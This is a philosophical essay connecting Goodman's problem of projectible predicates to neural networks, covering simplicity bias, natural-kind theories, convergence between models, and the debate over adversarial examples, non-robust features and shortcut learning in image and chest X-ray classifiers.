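### What networks find simple

Even a single unit of a neural network is biased toward the simplest functions before it has seen any data. A unit with two yes-or-no inputs, written as 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight, adds a third number and answers yes if the total is positive. There are sixteen ways to assign answers to the four possible input pairs. If we draw the two weights and the third number at random from the same bell curve, the unit gives the same answer to all four pairs 55 percent of the time. If all sixteen assignments were equally likely, this would happen 12.5 percent of the time.

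Researchers have run the same kind of experiment on networks of several layers. A typical small network takes seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations, so it could compute any of 2¹²⁸ functions. The researchers set its weights at random many times, record the function each setting produces, and compress that function's list of 128 answers to estimate its description length. The functions that come up repeatedly have short compressed lists, while a typical function would almost never come up. This preference for simple functions helps explain why networks with far more weights than training examples can still predict new cases. In some types of network, though, it fades if the weights start out much larger.

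The preference also depends on how the inputs are encoded. If the single unit receives −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, it gives the same answer to every input only 22 percent of the time. Scrambling the pixels of all images in the same way makes no difference to a network where every input connects to every unit in the first layer, so an ordinary picture of a cat is no simpler for it than a scrambled one. But the ordinary picture is much simpler for a network built to detect local patterns.

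The choice of code can even decide between green and grue. Suppose a unit learns to predict an emerald's color, with a positive total for green and a negative one for blue. Its only input is a code for whether the stone's first viewing falls before 2040. Both adjustable numbers start at zero. Training changes each in proportion to the input it multiplies, with the standalone number treated as if its input were always 1. All the training emeralds are green and come from before 2040. The unit's total for a newly found emerald in 2041, compared with its total for the training emeralds, is as follows:

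| Code before 2040 | Code from 2040 on | Total for the new emerald | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | green |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | green, with less confidence |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| −1 | 2 | −50% | blue |

Every row uses the same data, unit and training method. The last pair of codes looks contrived, but people choose the codes only for the first layer of a large network. Every later layer works on numbers that earlier layers learned to produce, and those numbers determine whether a concept like C is simple or complex for the network. Even in those later layers, a simple feature may be a shortcut that fails when the setting changes.

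## Could the causal structure of the world do the work of a track record?

Unlike the length of a description, causal relations don't depend on the language used, so several philosophers have looked to them to settle which concepts are fit for generalization. Emeralds are green because traces of chromium or vanadium absorb some of the other colors in daylight, and they do this whether or not anyone has dug up the stone. For emeralds first seen after 2040 to be blue, something would have to link the chemistry of a buried stone to the date someone finds it, and nobody knows of anything that does.

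On this approach, a concept is projectible if the examined things that fall under it are alike for a reason that also applies to the unexamined ones. Past use doesn't matter, so a concept a machine formed last week could qualify.

### From color to chemistry

The approach owes a lot to W. V. Quine, who disagreed with Goodman about where projectibility comes from. For Quine, a projectible predicate is one that is true of all and only the things of a kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a *natural kind* as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, credited people with an "innate flair" for such kinds, and thought they first sort things into kinds by how alike the things seem.

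This sense of likeness must be partly inborn. An animal that earns a reward for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle, and without some such bias it could not learn from the reward. Quine thought natural selection explains why the bias works as well as it does, and Gärdenfors later made a similar argument about conceptual spaces.

But our inborn sense of likeness is only a starting point. "Color is king in our innate quality space," Quine wrote, and he added that it counts for little in the universe at large. Chemists learned to compare substances by their molecules, and biologists to compare organisms by their ancestors or genes. Quine expected each mature science to define its own exact standard of likeness in this way and to stop needing the general notion of a natural kind. Khalidi, in *Naturalizing Kinds*, accepts most of this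 account but keeps the notion. On his view, if chemists' molecular groups support predictions and explanations, they are natural kinds, whether or not anyone still talks about likeness.

A network's internal space is also a standard of likeness, shaped by training instead of evolution. Quine's story gives us no reason to treat either this standard or the human one as specially authoritative, and scientists have already replaced the human one many times. We have to judge both by how things behave.

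*Projectibility and Science* (Hatef, 2024) describes three places to look for entrenchment. Goodman found it in language and Quine in human cognition. Other philosophers, including Richard Boyd, look for it in the world, where a kind is entrenched if it is part of nature's causal structure.

### Clusters and what holds them together

Boyd's theory starts from the fact that many useful categories have no strict definition. Lions roar, live in prides and carry their young for about 110 days, and the males have manes. A mute lion with no mane is still a lion, so none of these properties is essential, but they occur together far more often than they would by chance. Boyd calls such a group a *homeostatic property cluster*, because some causal mechanism keeps the properties together, much as the body keeps its temperature steady. Either an underlying mechanism produces them all, or having some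 of them makes the others more likely.

For species, the main mechanism on Boyd's account is interbreeding, which keeps the same genes circulating in the population. Other philosophers have added common descent and the pressures of a shared environment. Together these explain why a zoologist who has timed a few lion pregnancies can predict how long the next will last. They also explain why unusual individuals still belong to the species, since a lion without a mane shares the other lions' ancestry and breeds with the same population. The cluster of traits can change over generations while the species survives.

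Diseases may work in the same way. According to de Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, the bodily process behind a disease makes its symptoms, laboratory findings, response to treatment and likely outcome tend to occur together. The common cold is different. Khalidi points out that many unrelated viruses cause what people call a cold, so the name doesn't pick out a single disease. Doctors can still predict a runny nose, but a drug's success against the virus in one patient is little reason to expect it to work for the next. A category can be projectible for some properties and not for others, depending on which of them share a cause.

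Boyd (1991) holds that people discover the definition of a kind, because the causal structure of the world determines which properties belong to the cluster. For example, biologists introduced the word "vertebrate" for animals with a spinal column. They later concluded that common descent was the more important link, and they now count some animals without a spinal column as vertebrates.

This matters for machine concepts because they rarely match kinds exactly. On Goodman's theory, even a near match is a different predicate, whereas on Boyd's view people can treat the machine's concept as a first approximation to a real kind and correct it as they learn more. Boyd's view makes Boge's functional concept proxies less troubling, provided that the proxy roughly corresponds to a real kind and that people can find out where the two differ.

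### A cell type that software found

Boyd's theory places three conditions on a machine concept. The cases the concept picks out must share a cluster of properties, and some mechanism must hold the cluster together. The concept must pick out those cases because of the mechanism, rather than through a side effect that happened to accompany the mechanism in training.

Biologists found a case that meets all three in the lining of the lungs. In 2018, two research groups measured which genes were active in thousands of individual airway cells. They used software to group the cells with the most similar patterns of activity, without giving it a list of known cell types. Most of the groups matched familiar types, but one very small group did not fit any type that biologists had described in the airway. CFTR, the gene whose faults cause cystic fibrosis, was very active in its cells.

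These cells also shared the activity of many other genes, which is why they formed a cluster. One of those genes, FOXI1, makes a protein that switches on other genes. When researchers made cultured human airway cells produce that protein, more cells of the new type appeared, which is good evidence of a mechanism. The software sorted cells by gene activity, and FOXI1 controls much of the activity that set this group apart. The software therefore found the group because of the mechanism, even though nobody had given it any information about FOXI1.

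The third condition could easily have failed. Cells under stress switch on stress genes, so if one batch had sat longer before measurement, the software might have grouped those cells together. The cells would have shared properties, and those properties would have had a cause, but the cause would have been a laboratory delay. The group would have been an artifact from which biologists could have learned nothing about lungs.

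When the software produced the new group, nobody had projected it, so Goodman's rules would have ranked it no higher than a gerrymandered rival. Boyd could say that the group was already projectible, because FOXI1 had been active in lungs long before anyone could measure it.

This case is easier than most, though. The new cells resembled *ionocytes*, which regulate salt in fish gills and frog skin, so biologists could adapt an existing name and call them pulmonary ionocytes. They could also check the finding without the software. If a feature of a protein model matched no label in any database, researchers would have to find the shared properties and the mechanism with much less to guide them.

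### Which clusters, and for whose purposes?

The world contains more clusters than anyone needs. Chymotrypsin, which digests protein in the gut, and subtilisin, which bacteria produce, both cut proteins with the same three amino acids in the same arrangement, but they evolved separately and their overall shapes are entirely different. Suppose one protein model has a concept that covers both enzymes, and another has one that covers only chymotrypsin and its relatives. Both concepts track similarities that have a cause. The first supports predictions about which chemicals will block an enzyme, because those depend on the three amino acids, and the second supports predictions about the enzyme's overall shape, because relatives inherit it from a common ancestor.

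Neither concept is better for every purpose, and some philosophers therefore doubt that nature has a single set of kinds. John Dupré defends what he calls promiscuous realism, the view that everyday classifications are as legitimate as scientific ones. Khalidi agrees that different purposes call for different classifications, but he gives priority to the purpose of finding things out. We can learn nothing more about "aquarium fish" as a group than that people like to keep them. Biologists' category "fish" covers more than thirty thousand species that don't form a single branch of the family tree, and some, such as tuna, are unusual in warming their own blood. Even so, anyone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a fish can expect it to have gills, fins and scales, and to lay eggs.

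Khalidi's replies, which draw partly on John Stuart Mill, suggest a test for machine concepts. Mill complained that Linnaeus sorted plants by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers, which produced groups whose members had little else in common. Khalidi wants a natural kind to have several important properties that don't follow trivially from one another. Every machine concept exists because it helped with the task the system was trained on, such as predicting hidden amino acids. If the concept's members share nothing beyond what helps with that task, it is like one of Linnaeus's groups. If they also share a location in the cell or a response to heat, which the model never had to predict, that is good evidence that the concept picks out a natural kind.

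Carl Craver has argued that where one mechanism stops and another begins depends partly on what researchers want to explain. If so, Boyd's theory relies partly on human interests where it was supposed to rely on the world. This may be tolerable. In the case of ionocytes, biologists decide whether FOXI1 alone counts as the mechanism or only as part of a larger one, but their decision doesn't affect what happens in a cell when FOXI1 switches on.

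### Kinds without a mechanism

Some projectible categories have no mechanism to hold them together. P. D. Magnus gives the example of electrons. Every electron has the same mass and charge, and physicists can safely generalize from a few to all of them, but no process keeps that mass and charge together. In *Scientific kinds*, Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014) complain that Boyd's theory neglects many kinds. Ereshefsky had also objected that the theory sorts organisms by similarity, while most biologists who classify them care more about ancestry. Crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, although they look and live more like lizards. Khalidi doesn't consider this objection fatal, since some biologists take accumulated differences into account, but he agrees that Boyd's theory can't cover every natural kind.

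Matthew Slater's remedy is to drop the mechanism. On his account, a cluster only has to be stable, so that finding some of its properties is a reliable sign of the rest, whatever the reason. This covers electrons and makes it easier for a machine concept to qualify, because researchers wouldn't need to know why the properties go together. But it gives people less help in choosing between a concept and its gerrymandered rival. A cluster is stable only if its properties still go together in cases nobody has examined, and those are the cases about which the two concepts lead to different predictions.

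*Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks* (Khalidi 2018) keeps the causes but drops the mechanism that maintains the cluster. It identifies a kind with one or more core properties that cause others. Gold's 79 protons determine how its electrons are arranged, which in turn determines its color and how it reacts with other elements. Nothing needs to keep these properties in balance, because the first causes the rest. This version seems the most useful for machine concepts because it covers more kinds than Boyd's and still gives people a reason to expect the next case to be like the last.

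### The case of chess

Whether White can force a win from a chess position follows logically from the rules, not from causes of this sort. Computers have worked out the answer for every position with seven or fewer pieces. If "favors White" means that White wins with best play, "all C positions favor White" is a mathematical conjecture, and experience is only an indirect guide to whether it is true. C would probably not qualify as a natural kind under Khalidi's requirement that a kind's properties not follow logically from one another.

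Causes in chess affect which positions arise. A pawn that captures moves to an adjacent file, or column. This can leave two pawns of one color on the new file and none on the old one, so doubled pawns and open lines for the rooks often appear together. A concept that relied on this pairing might work well in real games and fail in a composed puzzle. Similarly, AlphaZero's concepts may work partly because of how it plays against itself, and they may be less reliable in positions that such play would never produce.

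The rules do rule out one thing that would be hard to exclude in nature. They make no reference to which positions people have examined, so whether a position is winning can't depend on it. Suppose researchers fix C and then draw ten thousand positions at random from the family, and C is right about all of them. If C were wrong about even one position in a thousand across the family, the chance of so clean a result would be

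0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. If C* were the better guide, C would have to be wrong about every position outside the sample, which is far less likely still. This argument is Valiant's guarantee with a single rule on the list, and it doesn't need a track record, a simple language or a natural kind. C* can't benefit from it, since nobody could define C* until the sample existed.

A similar argument works for emeralds if miners dig them up at random and if looking at a stone neither changes its color nor is correlated with it. But miners don't dig at random, since they take the stones they can reach. People learned from experience with stones and light that looking makes no difference. In chess the corresponding assumption is true because people wrote the rules, but in science it is a generalization from examined cases.

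### Being projectible and being known to be

A concept may therefore fit the causal structure of the world without anyone being able to know that it does. Hatef argues that we have no way to look up whether a concept is entrenched in the world, whereas we can find out whether a word is entrenched in language by studying how speakers use it, and psychologists can study which similarities people find natural.

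Scientists generalize too, so they need to tell projectible predicates from the rest before they can learn the causes that are supposed to separate them. This is a problem for the usual answer, which leaves the matter to science. Hatef considers an answer based on the work of Hilary Kornblith, who points out that a single case is enough when a population is uniform. We learn as much from one sample of copper that conducts electricity as from a thousand. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff found his rules for the composition of all DNA in samples from only nine types of organism. But such inferences depend on already knowing that copper or DNA is the sort of thing that is uniform, which is the knowledge in question.

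Hatef's solution relies on philosophical arguments for the reality of scientific kinds. Scientists' intentions help cause people to adopt a theoretical category, but the thing it refers to doesn't depend on intentions the way money does. Atoms and genes began as theoretical posits, and better instruments later made them observable, which is hard to imagine happening to money. Similarly, training causes a network to form a concept, but if the concept tracks a kind, the kind would exist even if nobody had built the network. Hatef concedes that the argument is circular if it ultimately rests on induction, and the most popular argument for realism, that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle, may well rest on it.

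Causal knowledge still helps with new concepts, even if it doesn't completely escape this circle. When people discovered pulmonary ionocytes, the concept had no track record, but they already knew a great deal about genes and cells. They could explain why the new concept works using older ones such as "gene" and "protein", which are among the best entrenched predicates in biology. The new concept didn't need its own track record because those of the older concepts supported the explanation.

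That helps only if people can state the mechanism. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers could locate a representation in a language model and measure its effects on the model's behavior without being able to say what distinction it represents. If the mechanism behind a kind were equally hard to put into words, people could not explain it with established concepts and would need some other sign that the concept tracks a kind.

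### Agreement between machines

If several separately trained systems draw the same distinction, the distinction may reflect the causal structure of the world, because that could be the simplest explanation for their agreement.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a bold version of this idea, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. As Pierucci and colleagues summarize it, increasingly capable models tend toward a shared statistical representation of reality, even if they are trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data, such as images and text. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, images and text are shadows of the same world, and a system that learns enough from either might work out what that world is like.

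Testing this is harder than it sounds, because two networks can hold the same information in completely different numbers. Researchers therefore compare relations between cases. They run the same n cases through both networks and ask whether cases that are close together in one are also close together in the other. One common score, called *centered kernel alignment*, does this for all the pairs at once and runs from 0 to 1. It has a weakness that a simple calculation brings out. Suppose two networks describe each case with d purely random numbers. They have nothing in common, but their score will be about

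d / (n + d)

With a thousand cases, this gives:

| Numbers per case (d) | Score for two unrelated networks |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 |

More capable networks also tend to be larger. If researchers don't correct for size, networks may appear to become more alike as they improve only because they are getting bigger.

Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić reanalyzed the evidence with a correction for scale. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the correction left much weaker evidence that whole representations converge, but the agreement about local neighborhoods persisted. Two models might place the same proteins closest to a given one but differ in how far apart they place the large families. Gröger, Wen and Brbić called the more modest claim, that local neighborhoods converge, the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*.

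The surviving part of the agreement, about which cases are similar, is the more useful part for projection. People usually generalize from a few cases to similar ones, and two models that agree on which cases are similar will tend to extend a finding in the same way. The agreement gives less support for projections to cases unlike any examined before, because those projections depend on the large-scale arrangement of cases.

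Agreement also doesn't make a distinction intelligible. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two systems could converge on a distinction that people have no adequate description for. They also describe a proposal that the features networks share are especially likely to match responses in the human brain. If that is right, a search for agreement would mostly find concepts people already have and would miss some of the most novel ones.

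### What the machines share

The explorers' maps are good evidence only if the explorers didn't copy from one another or use the same faulty compass. Suppose that every model will find a concept if it corresponds to a real kind, and that each has a 5 percent chance of arriving at it by accident if it does not. If the accidents are independent, each additional model that has the concept makes a real kind 20 times more likely relative to the alternative. Now add a 5 percent chance that the shared training data contains a quirk that leads every model to the same false concept. The odds in favor of a real kind change as follows:

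| Models that agree | Independent accidents only | With a possible shared quirk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 2 | 400 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 3 | 8,000 to 1 | just under 20 to 1 |

With the shared quirk, no number of models can push the odds past 20 to 1. The second model helps, but the third adds almost nothing. The percentages are invented, but there is a limit like this whenever the models share a source of error.

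Scientific models often have overlapping training data and similar designs. ESM-2 learned from public collections of protein sequences. AlphaFold2 learned from experimentally determined structures, but it also takes in related sequences for each protein, from many of the same collections. Those collections contain far more proteins from well-studied organisms than from most others, and the experimental structures overrepresent proteins that are easy to work with in a laboratory. Several later models trained partly on structures that AlphaFold2 had predicted, so some of their agreement with AlphaFold2 is copied from it. Many of the models are also built from similar components, which makes similar functions simple for them to represent. An image altered to fool one network will often fool another, so networks can even share sensitivities that look like mistakes.

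A more informative comparison would use models with as little in common as possible. Biologists could train one model on sequences from bacteria and another on microscope images of human cells, then check whether both separate the same groups of proteins. A quirk in either dataset would be less likely to explain agreement between the models, though the agreement could still come from something the two fields share, such as a tendency to study the proteins that matter most in medicine.

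Chess offers one comparison of this kind. The familiar concepts in AlphaZero's network couldn't have come from human games, but AlphaZero and human players shared the rules, which determine who is winning. This is good evidence that ideas such as king safety reflect something about chess rather than the habits of human players.

The same comparison can't support a concept that people lack, so researchers would need another program. Leela Chess Zero is an obvious candidate, but its developers modeled it on AlphaZero, and it also learned from self-play. If it also had C, that would show that C is not an accident of one training run, but not whether C comes from chess or from that way of learning it. A program with a different design would be a better test if it were strong enough. If it were much weaker than AlphaZero, its failure to find C would be little evidence against C, because even a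 real kind is found by only one system at first.

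## Can a feature predict well and still be the wrong one to project?

The same altered image can fool different networks. This now seems to happen often because the networks pick up the same patterns, rather than because they share a defect, as many researchers first thought. The patterns also seem to help the networks classify ordinary photographs, even though people can't see them. Before anyone relies on such a pattern, they need some idea of where it stops working.

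### Pictures that fool networks

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. In the best-known case, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but after researchers change the pixels by amounts too small to see, it labels the picture a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. To find the changes, a program calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel slightly would raise the network's score for the wrong answer, then changes the pixel in that direction. It may repeat this many times, keeping the total change under a fixed limit.

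Such small changes can work because a network adds up evidence from thousands of pixels. Suppose a small color picture consists of 3,072 numbers that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The numbers average 0.03 in pictures of cats and −0.03 in pictures of dogs. Guessing from the sign of a single number is right 51 percent of the time, while guessing from the sign of the total is right 95 percent of the time. If someone lowers every number in each cat picture by 0.06, nobody would notice, because the numbers vary by far more than that. But the totals are now typical of dog pictures, so guesses about these cat pictures are right only 5 percent of the time.

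The total in this example is a *non-robust feature*, which means that it predicts the label on natural data, but a change too small for people to notice can reverse its prediction. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines such features formally. A feature f assigns a number to each picture x, and the label y is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog.

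- The feature is *useful* if the average of y · f(x) is above zero.
- It is *robustly useful* if the average is still above zero after someone has made the most damaging allowed change to each picture.

In the example, the average is 92 before the change and −92 after it, so the total is useful but not robust.

### Mislabeled pictures that teach

Ilyas and colleagues wanted to know whether real photographs contain features like this. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, including dogs, frogs and horses, and proceeded as follows:

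1. They trained an ordinary network on the collection.
2. They assigned each training picture to a wrong class by a fixed rule, so that every dog became a "frog" and every frog a "horse".
3. They altered each picture slightly, until the network put it in the wrong class too, and stored it under the wrong label.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

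To a person, the pictures in the new training set look mislabeled. Anyone who learned from them by eye would call every frog a horse and get every answer wrong. The new network got 43.7 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Since the visible contents of each picture pointed to the wrong class, the network must have learned from the tiny changes. Those changes must contain patterns that also distinguish frogs from horses in ordinary photographs.

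In a second version they chose the new class at random, so the visible contents were unhelpful but not misleading. They also ran both versions on a set of larger photographs of animals from the ImageNet collection. The accuracies on ordinary test pictures were:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Larger animal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
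| Altered pictures, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The other main experiment tried to remove the non-robust features instead. Ilyas and colleagues first trained a network on pictures that a program kept altering to fool it (*adversarial training*), so that it learned to ignore patterns that small changes can reverse. Then they made a cleaned version of each training picture by starting from another picture, chosen at random, and adjusting it until it produced nearly the same internal representation in this robust network as the original did. Whatever the robust network ignored still came from the random picture, so it carried no information about the label.

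They trained a network on the cleaned pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on original CIFAR-10 photographs, both untouched and altered to fool it. As a control, they built another set by the same procedure from an ordinary network:

| Training | Untouched pictures | Small alterations | Larger alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, on original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
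| Ordinary, on cleaned pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on control pictures | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The cleaned pictures gave a network a fair amount of resistance without any special training, but they lowered its accuracy on untouched photographs by about ten points. Part of that drop may come from the crude procedure, since the control pictures also lowered accuracy by nearly eight points.

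Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a tail or ears are no more natural to a network than any other pattern that predicts equally well. "Non-robust" describes how a pattern relates to human vision. On natural photographs, such patterns are like "green" and unlike "grue", because they keep giving correct predictions for photographs that played no part in forming them.

### What other researchers found

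In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. *A Discussion of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features"* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were skeptical at first, but rebuilt the mislabeled training sets themselves and got the same effect. The comments are mostly about what the effect means.

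Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the tiny changes contained faint traces of ordinary visible features. He trained a simple classifier on the random-label pictures, using only ten features that provably resist small changes. It got 23.5 percent of ordinary pictures right, well above guessing, so visible features explain part of the random-label result. He compares this with a total of 88 percent, which seems to be the figure for the larger photographs. If the CIFAR-10 figure of 63.3 percent is the right comparison, visible features explain a larger share than he suggests. The same classifier trained on the shifted-label pictures got 6.8 percent, worse than guessing. The shifted-label result therefore holds up better, although its accuracies are lower.

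His other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), describes two ways to make a feature that fits the formal definition. An *ensemble* combines many weak, fragile features into one that predicts well, like the total in the cat and dog example. A *containment* mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. For example, we could average "the sky is blue" with random speckle. The mixture still predicts airplanes, and a tiny change to the speckle can reverse its prediction, but its only useful part is the blue sky. The formal definition doesn't distinguish the two, but the shifted-label experiment does, because altering a containment changes only the speckle and leaves the useful part attached to the wrong label.

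Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. He searched for changes that would fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. His examples fooled a new network in the intended way 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for ordinary adversarial examples. A network trained on his mislabeled pictures got only 2.5 percent of ordinary pictures right and mostly gave the shifted labels, as a person who learned from the same pictures would. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Ilyas and his coauthors accept this and say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs.

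Nakkiran also makes a point similar to Goodman's. He argues that every robust feature has a non-robust twin that agrees with it on the whole data distribution. He concludes that the formal definition of non-robust features is empty, because every dataset has them by that definition. These pairs resemble C and C*, but they are less troublesome. C* reverses on ordinary positions that nobody has happened to examine, whereas a non-robust twin reverses only on pictures that natural data does not contain. Someone sorting holiday photographs could use either feature, but someone whose pictures may come from an adversary needs the robust one.

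Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the tiny changes aren't necessary. He trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1 percent of test pictures right, and collected the 18,768 training pictures it had misclassified, with its wrong answers as their labels. A new network trained only on these unaltered pictures and wrong labels got 49.7 percent right. The first network's mistakes contain information about the features it uses, and a second network can recover some of them. Ilyas and colleagues reply that this is their own explanation, since the second network could not have done well on ordinary pictures if the recovered features had been useless.

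A later paper questions what "useful" means here. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, point out that if someone planted the same meaningless mark in every photograph of a frog, a network could use it to find frogs. They think a truly useful feature should help with several kinds of learning, so they tried three that use no labels: matching different versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. In each case they trained a network on pictures that contained only robust or only non-robust features, then measured how well a simple classifier could sort photographs using what the network had learned. They divided each score by the one they got with natural pictures and took the worst result over the four kinds of learning, including the ordinary kind:

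| Collection | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.13 |

The non-robust features worked much better with ordinary labeled training, where they scored 0.65 on Tiny-ImageNet. Li and colleagues therefore call them shortcuts that belong to one way of learning. They also found that altered pictures fool networks of different designs that learned in the same way, but rarely fool networks that learned in another way. Agreement between networks is therefore weaker evidence if they all learned in the same way.

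Their test may be too strict. A dealer can use the hallmark on a silver spoon to identify its maker, but not to guess the shape of the spoon's hidden half. The hallmark is still a real feature. A pattern that fails the test is specialized, as a planted mark also is, but it isn't necessarily spurious.

By 2026 the debate had mostly moved on from whether useful non-robust features exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats both kinds of adversarial example as real, separating those that use such features from bugs like Nakkiran's. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to medicine, where few people are trying to fool the network but a wrong answer can do more harm. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that robust networks do better than standard ones on a set of ordinary, unaltered test photographs, and attributes this to non-robust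 features that mislead the standard networks. If that holds up, non-robust features sometimes fail even without an adversary.

### Signal, noise and artifact

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) connects these experiments to Goodman. Non-robust features are unnatural by Quine's standard, because our inborn sense of similarity doesn't pick them out. But Quine treated that sense only as a starting point for science, so his account doesn't imply that predicates people can't perceive are unfit for projection. The similarities that networks detect might therefore give science a second starting point.

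Buckner's main example is protein folding. The first version of AlphaFold beat the best traditional models on 40 of 43 test proteins at its first contest. Other research suggested that networks might predict folding by detecting "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread along the whole chain of amino acids. Buckner speculates that these resemble the non-robust features in photographs, which are also predictive, spread out and hard for people to grasp. If so, the sensitivity that makes networks easy to fool may also help them predict how proteins fold better than people can. Should biologists rely on such patterns?

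He answers that it depends, and that the debate has overlooked a third category, *artifacts*. Researchers first thought networks were fooled because they had learned noise, meaning accidents of the training data. The 2019 experiments count against this, because the patterns predicted new cases and noise doesn't. The patterns could be signal, meaning real features of the things in the pictures. But they could also be artifacts, which the method of processing helps to produce and which may predict well without being properties of the thing studied.

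For example, lens flare in a photograph taken toward the sun shows where the light is and how strong it is, but its bright streaks and circles aren't in the sky. Their form depends on the lens as much as on the sun. Buckner gives another example from his own life. Whenever he cycled through one forest in Germany on a sunny day, the light flickering through the trees set off a visual migraine. He had no such migraines elsewhere in the country, so the jagged shapes in his vision were a perfect sign that he was in that forest, though they were not part of it.

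His third example is the *Gibbs phenomenon*. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Take a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1. The sum of the first N waves is

(4/π) × [sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + … ], with N terms in the brackets

Near each jump in the signal, the sum of waves overshoots, peaking at about 1.18 whether it has ten waves or a thousand. Adding waves only moves the peak closer to the jump. The peak is an excellent guide to where the signal jumps but a bad guide to the signal's height, which is never above 1.

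Buckner allows that some features networks detect may be real even though people can't see them. Many birds, for example, have a kind of color-detecting cell that most people lack, so a patch of feathers that looks dull to us may be vivid to a mate. That color contrast is real, and we might need to know about it to understand the bird's display. We could wrongly dismiss such a feature as an artifact, or mistake an artifact for a real feature, and in unfamiliar areas of science nobody has the right answer to compare with.

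Whether something counts as an artifact also depends on purpose. J. J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares (one fan counted 721) because he wanted the future to look bright, so they were an intended part of the picture. An engineer who wants to find jumps may welcome the Gibbs overshoot. Errors arise when someone misreads the feature, for example by taking a flare for a weapon firing or the overshoot for the height of the signal.

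Buckner therefore wants researchers to develop a theory of artifacts for neural networks, and he makes three proposals:

- Researchers should classify the useful features that people can't recognize, and find out which choices in a network's design produce each kind. Goh's two types are a start. Buckner thinks a mature science might keep ensembles, but would have little reason to keep containments, because the robust feature inside one predicts better alone.
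- They should look for the same feature with many different methods, as sociologists do when they can't fully trust any one survey. This depends on the first proposal, because researchers who don't know which design choice produces a feature don't know what to vary.
- They should check whether acting on the feature changes the outcome. (Acting on Buckner's migraine would not have changed the forest.)

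The first proposal has a precedent. Early networks that generated pictures covered them with faint checkerboard patterns. Researchers traced the patterns to the way one step of the calculation spaced its overlapping patches, and found a way to reduce them. They could do this partly because everyone could see the patterns and nobody wanted them. Finding the cause is harder when people can't perceive the feature or can't agree on whether it is an error.

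Lens flare also shows that a predicate can be an artifact and still be projectible. Someone who has learned what flares look like through one lens can usually predict the sun's position in the next photograph taken with it. Flares look different through another lens, and there are none with the naked eye. The generalization holds for photographs from that lens but not for views of the sky, so users of a feature need to know the range over which it holds.

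### Two features in chest X-rays

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts well in the training setting and fails when the setting changes. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found one in neural networks trained to detect pneumonia. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. The share of X-rays showing pneumonia was 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent at NIH and 1.0 percent at Indiana.

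Each network's score is the chance that it would rank a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect network scores 1. A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

The researchers also trained a network to tell which of the two places an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9 percent of the time. One clue was the small metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image. Since an X-ray from Mount Sinai was almost thirty times as likely to show pneumonia, ranking patients by hospital scored 0.861 without any information about their lungs. That is higher than the pneumonia network's score in Indiana, where ranking by hospital was no help.

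To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues chose subsets of the X-rays in which both places had the same rate of pneumonia. A network trained on these did about as well in Indiana as on X-rays from those two places. When they made the disease ten times as common in one place as in the other, the score rose on X-rays from the two places but not in Indiana. The original network had learned something about pneumonia, since 0.815 is far better than guessing, but part of its apparent skill came from recognizing the hospital.

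The second feature is much stranger. In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could tell from an X-ray whether patients described themselves as Asian, Black or white, with scores between 0.91 and 0.99. Radiologists can't do this. The researchers tried to find out what the networks were using, but body mass index alone scored only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses 0.61. Networks could still identify race when trained on images filtered until radiologists couldn't recognize them as X-rays.

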